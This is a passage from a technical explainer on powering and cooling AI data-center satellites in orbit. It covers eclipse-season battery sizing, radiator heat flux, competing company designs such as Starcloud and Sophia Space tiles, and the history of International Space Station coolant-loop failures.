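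The match is imperfect because the orbit follows the Sun's average position. Earth's tilted axis moves the Sun's actual position 23.4 degrees north and south over the year, and the orbit is tilted about eight degrees from the poles. Around one solstice these angles add up, putting the Sun 31 degrees away from the line perpendicular to the orbit. The satellite then passes through Earth's shadow on every orbit.

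Cooper and Nikas (2026), in *Eclipse-minimising sun-synchronous orbits in a mean-Sun rotating frame*, calculate how long it stays there. The share of each orbit in shadow is

*f* = (1 / π) × arccos(√(1 − *c*²) / cos *β*)

where *c* is Earth's radius divided by the radius of the orbit, and *β* is the Sun's angle above the orbital plane. At 600 km, *c* is 0.914. Eclipses begin when *β* falls below 66 degrees, and on the worst day it reaches about 59. The satellite then spends 21 percent of its 97-minute orbit in the dark.

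The last column of this table adds the energy that 120 kW of computing would use during the longest eclipse.

| Altitude | Days a year with eclipses | Hours in shadow a year | Longest eclipse | Energy at 120 kW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 km | 102 | 474 | 22.7 min | 45 kWh |
| 600 km | 92 | 379 | 20.7 min | 41 kWh |
| 800 km | 74 | 234 | 16.9 min | 34 kWh |
| 1,000 km | 56 | 130 | 13.0 min | 26 kWh |
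| 1,400 km | 0 | 0 | – | – |

These figures are reliable because the formula's predictions agree within days with the published eclipse seasons of three solar observatories in such orbits. For one of them, the European satellite PROBA-2, Cooper and Nikas predict 80 days of eclipses lasting up to 18.3 minutes, and its operators report about 80 days and up to 18 minutes.

At 600 km, AI1 satellites would be in sunlight 95.7 percent of the time, although SpaceX writes that they "capture continuous solar power". In its license application, SpaceX claimed more than 99 percent for high orbits. Cooper and Nikas put the altitude needed for that at about 1,110 km, above the 1,002 km ceiling of the license SpaceX received.

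*Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* proposes an orbit at about 1,600 km with no eclipses. The satellite would not need a large battery, but it would fly through the protons of the inner Van Allen belt, where radiation is far stronger than at 600 km.

SpaceX's application also included orbits tilted only 30 degrees from the equator. At an altitude of 500 km, satellites in these orbits would be in shadow 36 percent of the time, for up to 36 minutes per orbit. Running the computers at 120 kW through the longest eclipse takes 72 kWh.

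The Sun's seasonal swing also reduces the array's output in sunlight, by 14 percent at the worst solstice if the satellite always keeps the same side towards Earth and the array lies in the plane of the orbit. The radiator is then no longer exactly edge-on to the Sun, so it absorbs some sunlight. A coating that absorbs 10 percent of the light that hits it would take in up to 70 watts per square metre, or 7 percent of the radiator's net heat output at 45°C. One that had darkened to absorb 30 percent would take in about 210 watts per square metre.

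The satellite can avoid both losses by rolling slowly about the line to the Sun as it circles Earth. This keeps the array facing the Sun squarely and the radiator vertical and edge-on to the Sun. However, the satellite's underside no longer points straight down, so its antennas and lasers have to compensate.

### Running or pausing in the dark

Keeping 120 kW of computers running for 20 minutes takes

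120 kW × 1/3 h = 40 kWh

before losses, which is about what the battery of a small electric car holds. The battery itself has to hold more, because draining it completely would wear it out and its capacity shrinks with age. *Orbital Data Centers* gives its mass as

*M* = *P* × *t* / (*e* × *d* × *a*)

where *e* is the energy stored per kilogram, *d* the fraction that the satellite may use on each cycle and *a* the fraction of capacity left at the end of the mission. With 200 watt-hours per kilogram, 60 percent and 80 percent, all within the paper's ranges, 40 kWh needs about 420 kg of battery. That is nearly the weight of Kyber Galaxy.

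*Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* gives a similar result. Its estimate for a satellite in geostationary orbit, where an eclipse can last 69 minutes, is 1.44 megawatt-hours of battery capacity per megawatt, with a battery weight of 9.6 to 19.2 tons. At the same weight per kilowatt-hour, AI1's 40 kWh would require 270 to 530 kg of batteries.

A dawn-dusk orbit drains the battery less often than most low orbits do. Cooper and Nikas count roughly 25,000 eclipses in five years for an ordinary low orbit, while a dawn-dusk orbit at 600 km has about 7,000. With fewer eclipses, the battery can drain more deeply in each one, so it can be lighter.

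The satellite could also slow or pause its work in the dark. The next table uses the same battery assumptions for a 20-minute eclipse.

| Computers during the eclipse | Energy | Battery | Computing time lost in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full 120 kW | 40 kWh | 420 kg | none |
| Half power | 20 kWh | 210 kg | equivalent to about 2% or less |
| Idle at 10 percent | 4 kWh | 40 kg | 4.3% |

On weight alone, pausing during eclipses looks better. In the June design, which would weigh about 2.1 tons, pausing would save almost a fifth of the satellite's mass and lose 4 percent of its computing. Operators know the time of every eclipse in advance, so software can finish or save its work beforehand. Idling also keeps the AI model in memory, so it is ready to resume.

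Pausing during eclipses suits long jobs better than a chatbot whose users are waiting. GeekRadar makes a related point about recovery from radiation faults, that how often the computer has to stop is what matters for queued work. At most 21 percent of the satellites in one dawn-dusk orbit at 600 km are in shadow at once, and the rest could take over urgent requests through the laser links. Satellites that cross the equator northbound at 6 a.m. local time have their eclipses around the December solstice, and those that cross at 6 p.m. have theirs around the June solstice, so an operator could also use both orbits to avoid having all the eclipses in the same season.

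After an eclipse, the array has to recharge the battery while it runs the computers. In terms of the shadow fraction *f*, the output it needs is

*P*(array) = *P* / *η* × [1 + *f* / ((1 − *f*) × *η*(battery))]

where *η* is the efficiency of conversion and distribution and *η*(battery) is the share of the charging energy that the battery returns. On the worst day at 600 km, with a battery that returns 90 percent, the bracket comes to 1.30. With a conversion efficiency of 92 percent, a 150 kW array could then support a constant load of 106 kW, compared with 138 kW in unbroken sunlight. The June design could therefore not have run its computers at 120 kW all through the eclipse season, whatever the size of its battery. SpaceX may mean the 120 kW as an average over the whole year.

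### Keeping the coolant liquid

An eclipse barely changes how much heat a radiator must shed if the radiator was already edge-on to the Sun and the computers keep running. If the computers stop, the radiator can soon become too cold.

At the cooling rate estimated earlier, a radiator receiving no heat from the computers would reach the freezing point of Nvidia's coolant in about ten minutes. By the end of a 20.7-minute eclipse, it would be at about −35°C. Ammonia would still be liquid at that temperature, about 40 degrees above its freezing point.

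Heaters are a poor way to keep a water-based radiator from freezing. Holding 110 m² of panel at −10°C takes about 42 kW, a third of the computers' average power. In a steady state, idle chips drawing 12 kW would keep the panel at only about −58°C, which is too cold for the water-based coolant but warm enough for ammonia. Even with every chip off, about 4.5 kW of heat would keep ammonia from freezing.

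In a satellite with an ammonia loop outside and Nvidia's mixture inside, the water in the mixture could still freeze, but only in the heat exchanger where the two loops meet, if the ammonia there is very cold. A bypass valve prevents this by sending some of the ammonia around the radiator, so the ammonia reaching the exchanger stays warm. The valve also keeps the supply temperature steady when the computers' load changes.

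During a long shutdown in sunlight, the satellite can also turn the radiator to face the Sun. A panel that absorbs a tenth of the sunlight would settle near −50°C, warm enough to keep ammonia liquid without heaters.

The array needs no such protection but has to survive larger temperature swings. An array weighing 1.5 kilograms per square metre cools from about 50°C to below −80°C during the longest eclipse and warms again within minutes of leaving the shadow. The repeated expansion and contraction strain its solder joints and hinges.

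### How the array ages

Radiation damages solar cells, and temperature swings and contamination reduce their output further. *Orbital Data Centers* estimates that an array will retain 75 to 95 percent of its original output at the end of a mission, depending on the orbit and the mission's length. At 85 percent, a 150 kW array would deliver about 127 kW. To still have 150 kW at the end, AI1 would need an array that starts at 176 kW and covers about 700 m².

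SpaceX has not said whether its figure of 250 watts per square metre applies to a new array or an old one. If it applies to a new one and the rest of the satellite still needs 30 kW, the power left for computing would fall from 120 to 97 kW as the array ages.

As the array ages, it produces less electricity, so there is less heat to remove. If all of its output ends up as heat in a 110 m² radiator, the ideal panel temperature drops from 73°C at 150 kW to 60°C at 127 kW. An array that starts out oversized may supply more power in its first years than the radiator can handle, and software then has to leave the surplus unused.

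### Conversion losses and high voltage

The array's electricity passes through converters that regulate its voltage, then through others that lower it to the roughly one volt that chips use. *Orbital Data Centers* gives an efficiency of 88 to 95 percent for the path from the array to the satellite's main supply line. A 150 kW array would therefore produce 8 to 18 kW of waste heat along that path and need another 8 to 19 m² of radiator at 45°C, not counting the losses at the computers.

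Raising the voltage reduces the heat produced in the cables, because the same power needs less current and the heat grows with the square of the current. A copper cable with a cross-section of one square centimetre that runs 20 metres each way, out and back, weighs about 36 kg. Carrying 150 kW, it would turn about 15 kW into heat at 100 volts and about 1 kW at 400 volts.

High voltage is harder to insulate in orbit. A hard vacuum is a good insulator, but a satellite in low orbit is surrounded by a thin gas of charged particles, which can trigger arcs on an exposed array at a few hundred volts or less. Gas trapped in a connector can also arc, because at certain low pressures air breaks down across a small gap at about 330 volts, much more easily than at sea level. Leaking coolant could create similar conditions, so designers have to seal the high-voltage parts and keep them away from the coolant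 lines.

The converters need cold plates too. Power electronics often tolerate higher temperatures than GPUs, so they can use coolant that has already passed the chips. Lithium-ion batteries last longest near room temperature and would age quickly in a loop at 45 to 55°C, so they need a cooler loop with its own small radiator.

Pumps add little by comparison. The 1.4 kW of pump power estimated earlier for a 150 kW loop requires about 6 m² of array and 1.5 m² of radiator. But the pumps also have to run during eclipses, so they should be among the last things software switches off when power is short.

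### Average power, peak power and throttling

A computing satellite's average rating can't exceed the power its solar array supplies after losses, or the heat its radiator sheds at a temperature the chips can tolerate. Its peak rating can exceed both for a time if the battery supplies the missing electricity and the hardware absorbs the excess heat. AI1's June peak of 150 kW for the computers equalled the array's entire output. The battery would have had to power the pumps and radios and cover converter losses, so the satellite could not have sustained that peak even with a perfect radiator.

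Storing electricity takes far less mass than storing heat. The July ratings of 160 kW on average and 250 kW at peak differ by 90 kW, which a 40 kWh battery could supply for 27 minutes. The time that a stored mass of coolant can absorb the same excess is

*t* = *m* × *c* × Δ*T* / *P*

where *m* is its mass, *c* its specific heat, Δ*T* the permitted rise in temperature and *P* the excess heat. An extra tank with 100 kg of Nvidia's mixture, allowed to warm by 10°C, stores about 4 megajoules, or 1.1 kWh. At 90 kW it would be used up in 44 seconds.

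The radiator and the computer absorb about another 10 megajoules as they warm by the same ten degrees. Together with the tank, they could take in 90 kW of excess heat for nearly three minutes. The system could handle a smaller excess for disproportionately longer, because the radiator emits more heat as it warms. If a 110 m² panel starts at 45°C, an excess of 20 kW would take about 20 minutes to warm the system by ten degrees.

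Wax that melts at about 50°C would store more heat than the tank. At 200 kilojoules per kilogram, typical for paraffin, 100 kg would absorb 20 megajoules as it melted, five times as much as the coolant. At 90 kW, that is still less than four minutes of heat, and the radiator then needs spare capacity to refreeze the wax.

Software has to throttle the chips when either store runs low. To avoid a sudden loss of speed, it can monitor the supply temperature and lower the power limit before the chips reach their own emergency threshold. It also has to keep enough charge in the battery for the next eclipse, so a peak shortly before the eclipse may have to be shorter than one just after the battery has recharged.

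Whether power or cooling limits the satellite first depends on the relative size of the array and the radiator. With the array of more than 250 kW that Jin reports and an unchanged 110 m² radiator, AI1 would reach its cooling limit well before it used all the power the array could supply.

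## How do Nvidia's other partners propose to get rid of the heat?

Nvidia's other partners plan to cool computers in orbit in two ways. Starcloud plans to pump coolant through large deployable radiators, as SpaceX does. Sophia Space wants to avoid pumps by spreading small chips over a wide panel, so that each chip's heat leaves through the surface behind it. Starcloud's first satellite ran an Nvidia data-center GPU in orbit but could not run it continuously, and the radiator Starcloud designed for continuous running has not flown.

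### Which company uses which chip

The six companies that NVIDIA named in March need very different amounts of cooling. Aetherflux, since renamed Cowboy Space, mentioned the Space-1 module, whose Rubin GPU would draw about two kilowatts at its ground settings. Sophia Space and Kepler Communications mentioned the Jetson Orin, which draws only about 7 to 60 watts, depending on the version. One face of a panel at 45°C sheds about 470 W/m² after accounting for the infrared it absorbs from Earth, so even a 60-watt Jetson needs a radiator only about 36 centimetres square.

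Kepler uses Jetson Orin to manage and route data on its communications satellites, and its statement does not mention cooling. Planet, which photographs Earth from orbit, named an Nvidia AI model but no chip for its satellites. Axiom Space, which is building a commercial space station, supplied no statement, and the release describes no hardware or cooling method for the company.

Starcloud did not name a chip in its statement either, but it has flown an H100 and is helping Nvidia develop Space-1. It has also said the most about cooling.

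### How Starcloud-1 cooled an H100

The satellite launched on November 2, 2025 and was still operational in May 2026, according to *STARCLOUD-1*, its entry in SatNOGS's public satellite database. NVIDIA's *How Starcloud Is Bringing Data Centers to Outer Space* gives its weight as 60 kilograms and compares it to a small fridge. It carries five Nvidia GPUs, including an H100.

Philip Johnston, Starcloud's chief executive, said in an interview for Sequoia Capital's *Greetings, Earthlings* that engineers submerged the motherboard, the power electronics and the GPUs in a phase-change material, which absorbs heat as it melts. He said the satellite could not run continuously with this method. Once all the material has melted, the computer has to stop or slow down until the material refreezes.

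Johnston did not name the material. Wax is a common choice. The University of Illinois' *Researchers take heat sink experiments to space* describes a small satellite, launched in August 2024, that carries wax heat sinks. The wax melts within the electronics' normal operating temperature range. The researchers are varying the duty cycle, the share of time the electronics run, to help other engineers plan how heavily to use their computers.

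Starcloud says that in December 2025 the satellite trained NanoGPT, a very small language model, and ran a version of Google's Gemini. Johnston later said it had also analyzed radar images. He told Sequoia Capital that the H100 itself had not yet failed in a way that required a restart, though power delivery and solid-state drives might need more attention.

Starcloud has been less open about temperatures. Johnston told Foust in *Starclouds path to 88,000 computing satellites* that the company had "an enormous amount of telemetry", but he gave no temperatures. He also gave no duty cycle when he described the cooling to Sequoia Capital.

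Starcloud-1's power supply limits its duty cycle. In MCJ's *AI Hits a Power Wall. Starcloud Launches Data Centers Into Orbit* (2026), Johnston said that the satellite draws one kilowatt at peak and runs on batteries much of the time. He also said that the next satellite would have about 10 kW and generate a hundred times as much power as the first. If those round numbers hold, Starcloud-1's solar panels produce about 100 watts, and it could run at peak power for no more than a tenth of the time.

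Such a low average makes cooling much easier. A ten-minute burst at one kilowatt releases 600 kilojoules, which about three kilograms of wax could absorb by melting. The satellite can then radiate the heat slowly. Radiating an average of 100 watts takes about 0.2 m² of its outer surface at 45°C, if that surface stays out of the Sun.

Starcloud-1 is therefore good evidence that an H100 can work in orbit, but it provides little evidence about cooling one continuously. The satellite's surface limits how fast it can lose heat, although NVIDIA called the vacuum of deep space an "infinite heat sink" before the launch.

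### The radiator on Starcloud-2

Starcloud-2 is the company's first attempt at continuous cooling. Coolant will flow past heat sinks on the GPUs and out to a large deployable radiator. Johnston told Sequoia Capital that the system had worked in thermal vacuum chambers, which reproduce the vacuum and temperatures of orbit. He also said his engineers spend about 70 percent of their time on heat.

Johnston usually gives the satellite's power as 8 kW, although he gives it as 10 kW in McKinsey's *The case for data centers in space*. An ideal panel would need 8.5 m² to shed 8 kW at 45°C, or about 11 m² if its surface averages 40°C and other parts of the satellite block some of its view of space. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Starcloud calls the radiator the largest commercial deployable one ever launched, but it would need to shed less than a tenth of the heat from a 72-GPU system.

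Johnston told Foust that, per watt, Starcloud's radiator has about a tenth of the mass of the International Space Station's radiators and costs about a hundredth as much. Based on Forethought's figure for the station's era, it would radiate about 130 watts per kilogram, and the one for 8 kW would weigh about 60 kg. Part of the improvement may come from a higher temperature, since computers can use warmer coolant than a crewed station. The same panel radiates about 60 percent more heat at 45°C than at 10°C.

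The launch has slipped. Starcloud promised on its website that the satellite would be fully operational by 2026, and in March 2026 it still planned to launch that year. In August, The Next Web's *Starcloud raised $250mn to buy rockets it cannot yet book* reported that Starcloud had booked two of the satellites on shared launches in 2027.

Starcloud is also preparing a computer for lunar orbit. Boyle (2026), in *Starcloud's AI computing payload will get a ride to lunar orbit*, reports that a Firefly spacecraft will carry it in 2028. A radiator would shed heat less easily in low lunar orbit than in Earth orbit, because the Moon's surface reaches about 120°C under a high Sun and then emits more than five times as much infrared per square metre as Earth does on average.

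### Checking the plan for five gigawatts

Starcloud first became known for a much larger design. *Why we should train AI in space* (Feilden, Oltean and Johnston, 2024) proposed a five-gigawatt data center with a solar array four kilometres on each side. Its radiators would lie in line with the array, and one face would always be in sunlight. Coolant would enter them at 35°C and leave at 5°C, so the paper assumes an average of 20°C.

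The white paper calculates the net heat flux as

*q* = 2*εσT*⁴ − *αS* − *αF*(*ρS* + *E*)

with an emissivity *ε* of 0.92, a solar absorptance *α* of 0.09 and a view factor *F* of 0.25. This gives 633 W/m². But the last term contains two mistakes, which a reader pointed out in a comment on Forethought's article. The paper multiplies Earth's infrared *E* by the absorptance for sunlight instead of the emissivity. It also counts the heat that Earth sends to one face, while counting the radiator's own output from both. The last column below corrects both mistakes by using the earlier formula for net heat flux, with the panel facing the Sun directly and the Sun high over the ground below.

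| Heat per square metre of panel at 20°C | White paper | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Radiated from both faces | 770 W | 770 W |
| Absorbed from direct sunlight | 123 W | 123 W |
| Absorbed from sunlight reflected by Earth | 9 W | 18 W |
| Absorbed from Earth's infrared | 5 W | 107 W |
| Net heat flux | 633 W | 522 W |

The corrected flux raises the radiator area needed for five gigawatts from 7.9 to 9.6 square kilometres. Feilden and colleagues wrote that the radiators need to be less than half the size of the solar array. With the correction, they need to be 60 percent of its size.

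This mistake does not rule out the design. Turning the radiators edge-on to the Sun would raise the net flux to about 645 W/m², slightly more than the paper claimed. Running the same sunlit panel warmer, at 45°C, would help even more. It would shed about 820 W/m², which reduces the area to 6.1 square kilometres.

Moving the heat to the radiators would be harder. To carry five gigawatts, water cooling from 35 to 5°C would have to flow at 40 tons a second. The paper proposes two-phase loops where practical, but even ammonia that half evaporates would have to flow at more than eight tons a second. Each of the paper's computing containers would hold 40 megawatts of hardware and, at the corrected flux, need a radiator about 280 metres on each side, so its coolant would have to travel hundreds of metres.

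### From one giant structure to 88,000 satellites

Starcloud now plans to start with separate satellites. Johnston told Sequoia Capital that joining them into one structure would make sense only for training large models, which he expects to become less than 1 percent of AI work. The company has asked the US regulator for permission to operate 88,000 satellites. Their design, Starcloud-3, has 200 kW of power and weighs about three tons.

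An ideal radiator for 200 kW would be 213 m² at 45°C. The step from Starcloud-2, which Johnston described as "just scaling it up", means 25 times as much heat and makes the radiator's mass a serious problem. At 130 watts per kilogram, the radiator would weigh 1.5 tons, half the mass of the satellite, leaving the other half for the computers, about 800 m² of solar array and everything else. Starcloud-3 therefore probably needs a better radiator than the one Johnston has described. One as light as Forethought thinks possible would weigh between 0.6 and 1.2 tons.

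Johnston also suggested using heat pumps to take heat from the chips' 60°C fluid and radiate it at 100°C. As with the heat pump considered earlier, the extra solar array would be larger than the radiator area saved. For 200 kW of heat, the radiator would shrink from 174 to 133 m², but the array would have to grow by about 190 m².

The choice of chip is also unsettled. Nvidia's current product page no longer lists Space-1, but in August 2026, five months after Huang's keynote, StorageNewsletter's *Starcloud Raises $250 Million at $2.3 Billion Valuation* carried an announcement that Starcloud and Nvidia were working on the module together. According to The Next Web, the module did not exist yet, and Starcloud hoped to fly it in late 2028. The most important number for cooling Space-1 is how hot the chip will run, and Johnston said that his engineers were still studying that.

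### Sophia Space's tiles

Sophia Space calls its product TILE. Payload's *Sophia Space raises 10m to build orbital data center precursor* describes a panel one square metre in area and one centimetre thick that can power four Jetson Orins. GeekWire also reports four processors but gives the size as four inches square. A tile that small could not power itself, because it would catch only 14 watts of sunlight, from which solar cells could make less than five watts of electricity.

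The design comes from work at Caltech and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Leon Alkalai, Sophia's co-founder, and six colleagues described it in *Space-Based Data Centers* (2025), a patent application that led to a patent in July 2026. Solar cells cover the side that faces the Sun. They can reach 100°C or more, so a gap between two thin plastic films keeps most of their heat away from the electronics. The chips sit behind the gap on a flexible circuit board, followed by a sheet of graphite that spreads the heat sideways and an aluminium surface that radiates it away from the Sun.

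One module in the application measures 60 by 60 metres and uses about one megawatt, or 278 watts per square metre. To shed that much heat from one face while absorbing Earth's infrared, a radiator needs to be only about 11°C. If another 100 watts per square metre leaked through from the solar cells, the radiator would need to be 30°C. At 45°C, the back of a tile could shed about 470 watts per square metre, but the front generates only 250 to 300. Sunlight therefore limits a tile's power before cooling does, as long as the heat can spread across the whole tile.

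Small chips make that easy. For a chip in the middle of a round sheet, the temperature drop between the chip's edge and the sheet's edge is

Δ*T* = *q* / (2*kt*) × [*R*² ln(*R* / *r*) − (*R*² − *r*²) / 2]

where *q* is the heat shed per square metre, *k* the conductivity of the sheet, *t* its thickness, *R* its radius and *r* the radius of the chip. The patent application's example is a 25-watt processor board with an area of 51 square centimetres. At 250 watts per square metre, it needs 0.1 m² of tile. A graphite sheet one millimetre thick, with a conductivity of 1,500 watts per metre per degree, would spread the heat with a drop of about 3°C.

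A Rubin GPU at 1,800 watts would need 7.2 m² of tile to supply its power. With the same graphite sheet and a contact area ten centimetres across, the formula gives a temperature drop of more than 500°C. The chip would shut down long before it got that hot. Thicker graphite would reduce the drop, but even a one-millimetre sheet weighs more than two kilograms per square metre.

Heat pipes, which the patent application allows for, or vapor chambers could spread a single GPU's heat better. But a whole Vera Rubin NVL72, which takes up less than one square metre of floor on the ground, would need about 900 m² of tiles at its maximum power of 227 kW. Nvidia would have to redesign the system to spread it over an area 30 metres square, because its GPUs depend on short electrical links and Sophia's tiles exchange data only through optical fibre.

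### One pumped system or many passive tiles

Alkalai argues that passive cooling will work better than pumped cooling as satellites grow. He told GeekWire that bringing all the heat into a central system becomes "almost impossible" above a certain power. He is right that distance is a problem for pumped systems, as the coolant flow in Starcloud's five-gigawatt design shows. A tile moves heat no more than about a metre, however many tiles the satellite has. But SpaceX and Starcloud can also avoid long pipes by launching more satellites of 100 to 200 kW, a size at which the pump needs only about 1 percent of the power.

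Tiles don't clearly save area either. They need no separate radiator, which for a 150 kW satellite would be 160 m² at 45°C. But an ordinary solar array loses heat from both faces and stays at about 50°C, while the cells on a tile lose heat only from the front and run about 50 degrees hotter. Silicon cells typically lose 0.3 to 0.4 percent of their output per degree, so the tile's cells would produce 15 to 20 percent less. To compensate, a 600 m² array would have to grow by roughly 105 to 150 m², which is nearly the area of the radiator that the tiles replace.

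Tiles need no coolant, pumps or pipes, so they avoid the failures these can cause. A damaged tile disables a few small processors, while a leak in a pumped loop could stop 72 GPUs unless a spare loop takes over. Aerospace America's *No fans needed* describes software that monitors each tile's temperature and workload and moves work away from tiles that fail. The article's comparison of 92 percent of a data center's power on Earth with 8 percent in orbit does not measure a saving in cooling, because the figure for Earth includes computing.

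The better choice depends on the work. Tiles suit many small jobs that can run separately, such as sorting satellite images. A compact system like Kyber Galaxy suits a large language model that needs dozens of GPUs to exchange data constantly. Its heat is concentrated, so it requires a pumped loop.

Sophia plans satellites with up to about 2,500 tiles. At 250 watts each, the tiles would total 625 kW. That is more than AI1, but it would be spread over 10,000 small processors if each tile carries four. Sophia has not yet flown a tile. Reim reports in *Sophia Space To Test Orbital Data Center Tech On Apex Sat* that the first test will be in 2027, on a satellite built by Apex. Sophia expects to start selling tiles in 2028.

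### Aetherflux's one-megawatt rocket stage

In May 2026, Aetherflux announced its new name, Cowboy Space, and a plan to turn the upper stage of its own rocket into a data center in orbit. Data Center Frontier's *Cowboy Space and the Case for Orbital AI Data Centers* says the stage will have a mass of 20 to 25 tons, about one megawatt of power and nearly 800 GPUs. The company aims to launch the first one in late 2028, according to Wall (2026) in *Cowboy Space unveils 'Big Iron' rocket to launch 20,000 AI data centers*.

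The published plan is vague about cooling. Data Center Frontier calls cooling one of the main constraints on the design but gives no radiator area, temperature or coolant type.

Radiating one megawatt at 45°C requires a minimum of about 1,060 m² of ideal panel, the area of four doubles tennis courts. The stage's own skin could not radiate that much. A cylinder seven metres wide and 20 metres long has 440 m² of side wall, which would shed about 200 kW at that temperature even with no sunlight on it. Cowboy Space will therefore have to unfold large radiators, as SpaceX does.

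Its mass budget leaves more room for radiators than Starcloud's does. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* gives a value of 10 kilograms per kilowatt, at which the radiators would weigh 10 tons, or 40 to 50 percent of the vehicle. At Forethought's more optimistic values, they would weigh three to six tons. Power may be tighter. One megawatt shared among 800 GPUs is 1,250 watts per GPU, which also has to cover everything else on board. In Nvidia's inference test on the ground, a power-limited NVL72 used about 1,400 watts per GPU, counted the same way.

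### The partners' plans side by side

The table lists each company's hardware and the stage its cooling has reached. "Not given" means the partner's published statement or plan described above omits the figure.

| Company | Nvidia hardware | Power | Cooling method | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starcloud, first satellite | H100 and four other GPUs | about 1 kW at peak | Phase-change material, not continuous | Flown, launched November 2025 |
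| Starcloud-2 | Several GPUs, including H100s | 8–10 kW | Pumped liquid, deployable radiator | Tested in vacuum chambers, flights booked for 2027 |
| Starcloud-3 | Not settled; Space-1 in development | 200 kW | Pumped liquid, deployable radiator, perhaps heat pumps | Proposed |
| Sophia Space | Jetson Orin | about 250 W per square metre of tile | Passive, each tile radiates from its back | First orbital test planned for 2027 |
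| Aetherflux (Cowboy Space) | Space-1 | 1 MW | Not given | Proposed, first launch planned for late 2028 |
| Axiom Space | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Kepler | Jetson Orin | Not given | Not given | In use on satellites, by Kepler's description |
| Planet | No chip for orbit named | Not given | Not given | Not given |

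## What can go wrong with radiators in orbit, and what does experience show?

Pumped radiators have cooled the International Space Station for about two decades. In its American cooling loops, worn pumps, leaking seals and a probable manufacturing flaw have caused more trouble than debris has. Astronauts replaced the failed pumps, but nobody could do that on a satellite like AI1. A computing satellite needs spares that are already connected, or it will lose some or all of its computing power when a part fails.

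### The station's ammonia loops

The International Space Station collects heat inside its modules with water and passes it to ammonia outside, because an ammonia leak indoors would poison the crew. NASA's *Active Thermal Control System (ATCS) Overview* (2021) describes two independent ammonia loops that can each reject 35 kW. Each loop has three folding radiators, which measure 23.3 by 3.4 metres when open and weigh 1,123 kg apiece.

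The six radiators cover about 475 m², far more than the 170 m² that *Nuclear Thermo-Electric Thruster* gives for the system. Together they weigh 6.7 tons. Pumps, tanks, valves and rotary joints bring the total to about 10 tons, not counting the pipes and heat exchangers.

The ammonia leaves the pumps at only 2.8°C. It has to be that cold because one of the water loops runs at 4°C to serve equipment such as the units that condition the cabin air.

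Rotary joints can hold the ISS radiators edge-on to the Sun in daylight and turn them to face Earth in shadow, where Earth's warmth helps keep the ammonia from freezing. But Rodriguez and Morton (2026), in *ISS Radiator Face Sheet Anomaly Investigation and Return to Function*, report that NASA normally parks the radiators at fixed angles, which reduces wear on the joints and limits contamination of the panels. It rotates them mainly in emergencies, such as the loss of one coolant loop.

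### Why the station sheds less heat per square metre

The station's design rating of 70 kW is equivalent to 147 watts per square metre of panel. In the June design, AI1's radiator would have to shed 1,091 W/m² on average, more than seven times as much. The next table breaks this difference into steps, using the ideal panel from earlier and allowing for the station's lower orbit.

| Panel | Heat shed per m² |
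|---|---|
| AI1 at its June average, surface at 56°C | 1,091 W |
| Ideal panel, ammonia cooling from 10 to 2.8°C | 500 W |
| Ideal panel, ammonia cooling from 10 to −40°C | 320 W |
| Station's design rating | 147 W |

The station's operating temperature lies between those in the two middle rows. Its control software targets −40°C at the radiator outlet, and a valve then mixes the cold ammonia with warm ammonia that has bypassed the radiator. With a heavy load, more ammonia flows through the panels and they stay warmer. Temperature therefore accounts for a factor of 2.2 to 3.4.

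The remaining factor of two to three comes mostly from conditions the ideal panel leaves out. A parked radiator catches sunlight. At 30 degrees from edge-on, a coating that absorbs 20 percent of sunlight would take in about 140 W/m², a large loss for such a cold panel. The station's modules and solar arrays also block some of the radiator's view of space. Designers add area for aging and the worst orientation, while the AI1 figure assumes perfect conditions. The allowances described earlier alone nearly doubled the radiator area for a ground rack.

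The radiators that cool the station's solar-power equipment support this explanation. Each measures 3.12 by 13.6 metres and can reject up to 14 kW, or 330 W/m². That is more than twice the main radiators' rating per square metre, although the hardware is of the same generation.

SpaceX does need better technology to save weight. The station's main radiators weigh 14 kg per square metre, including the mechanism that unfolds them. At that weight, AI1's 110 m² of radiator would weigh about 1.6 tons, three-quarters of the satellite's estimated mass. Heat per kilogram is a poor measure of progress unless the radiators being compared run at the same temperature, because the station's own panels would rise from 10 to 77 watts per kilogram if they could match AI1's output per square metre.

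### What has failed

| Date | Failure | Cause | Consequence | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004–2013 | Leak in a solar-power cooling loop | Faulty pump assembly | Loss rose to 2.3 kg of ammonia a day | Three spacewalks |
| Found September 2008 | Peeled skin on a main radiator | Probably a flaw in a coolant tube | One flow path out of use until 2025 | Ground controllers isolated and vented it |
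| July 2010 | Loop A pump stopped | Worn bearings | 17 days on one loop | Three spacewalks |
| 2011–2017 | Leak in Loop B | Seals in a hose connector | Loss rose to 46 kg of ammonia a year | Isolated from the ground, hoses removed by spacewalk |
| December 2013 | Loop A ran too cold | Stuck valve in the pump module | Loop degraded | Two spacewalks |
| December 2022 | Soyuz MS-22 lost its coolant | Probably a micrometeoroid | Unsafe for its crew | Replacement spacecraft |
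| October 2023 | Leak in Nauka's backup radiator | Not explained | No loss of cooling | Isolated by spacewalk |

Bruckner and Manco, in *ISS Ammonia Pump Failure, Recovery, and Lesson Learned*, traced the 2010 pump failure to a jet of ammonia that lubricated the rear bearing but also pushed the shaft sideways. On Earth, the rotor's weight had masked this small force. In orbit, the jet could overload the bearing at high speed, so NASA limited the remaining pumps to 12,500 revolutions per minute. During the 17 days on one cooling loop, the station cut its power use and put many experiments on standby.

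Astronauts also replaced the pump module after the 2013 valve failure because the valve was inside it, NASA explained. They finished in two spacewalks instead of the planned three, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *ISS Astronauts Complete Coolant Loop Repair in Just Two Spacewalks*. On an uncrewed satellite, either failure would permanently disable the loop unless it had a second pump and valve.

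Leaks are easier to handle remotely. *The International Space Station (ISS) Port 1 (P1) External Active Thermal Control* (Cowan, Bond and Metcalf, 2019) describes how engineers found the Loop B leak with a gas sensor on the station's robotic arm. Controllers then closed off one of the affected radiator's two flow paths and vented its ammonia into space. This stopped the leak but left the radiator with only one flow path until astronauts could fit new hoses.

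The earlier leak took longer to trace, partly because astronauts had to operate the valves by hand. In *The International Space Station 2B Photovoltaic Thermal Control System (PVTCS) Leak*, Vareha argues that valves controlled from the ground could have made every spacewalk unnecessary except the one to replace the pump. He acknowledges that extra valves would have added places for ammonia to leak.

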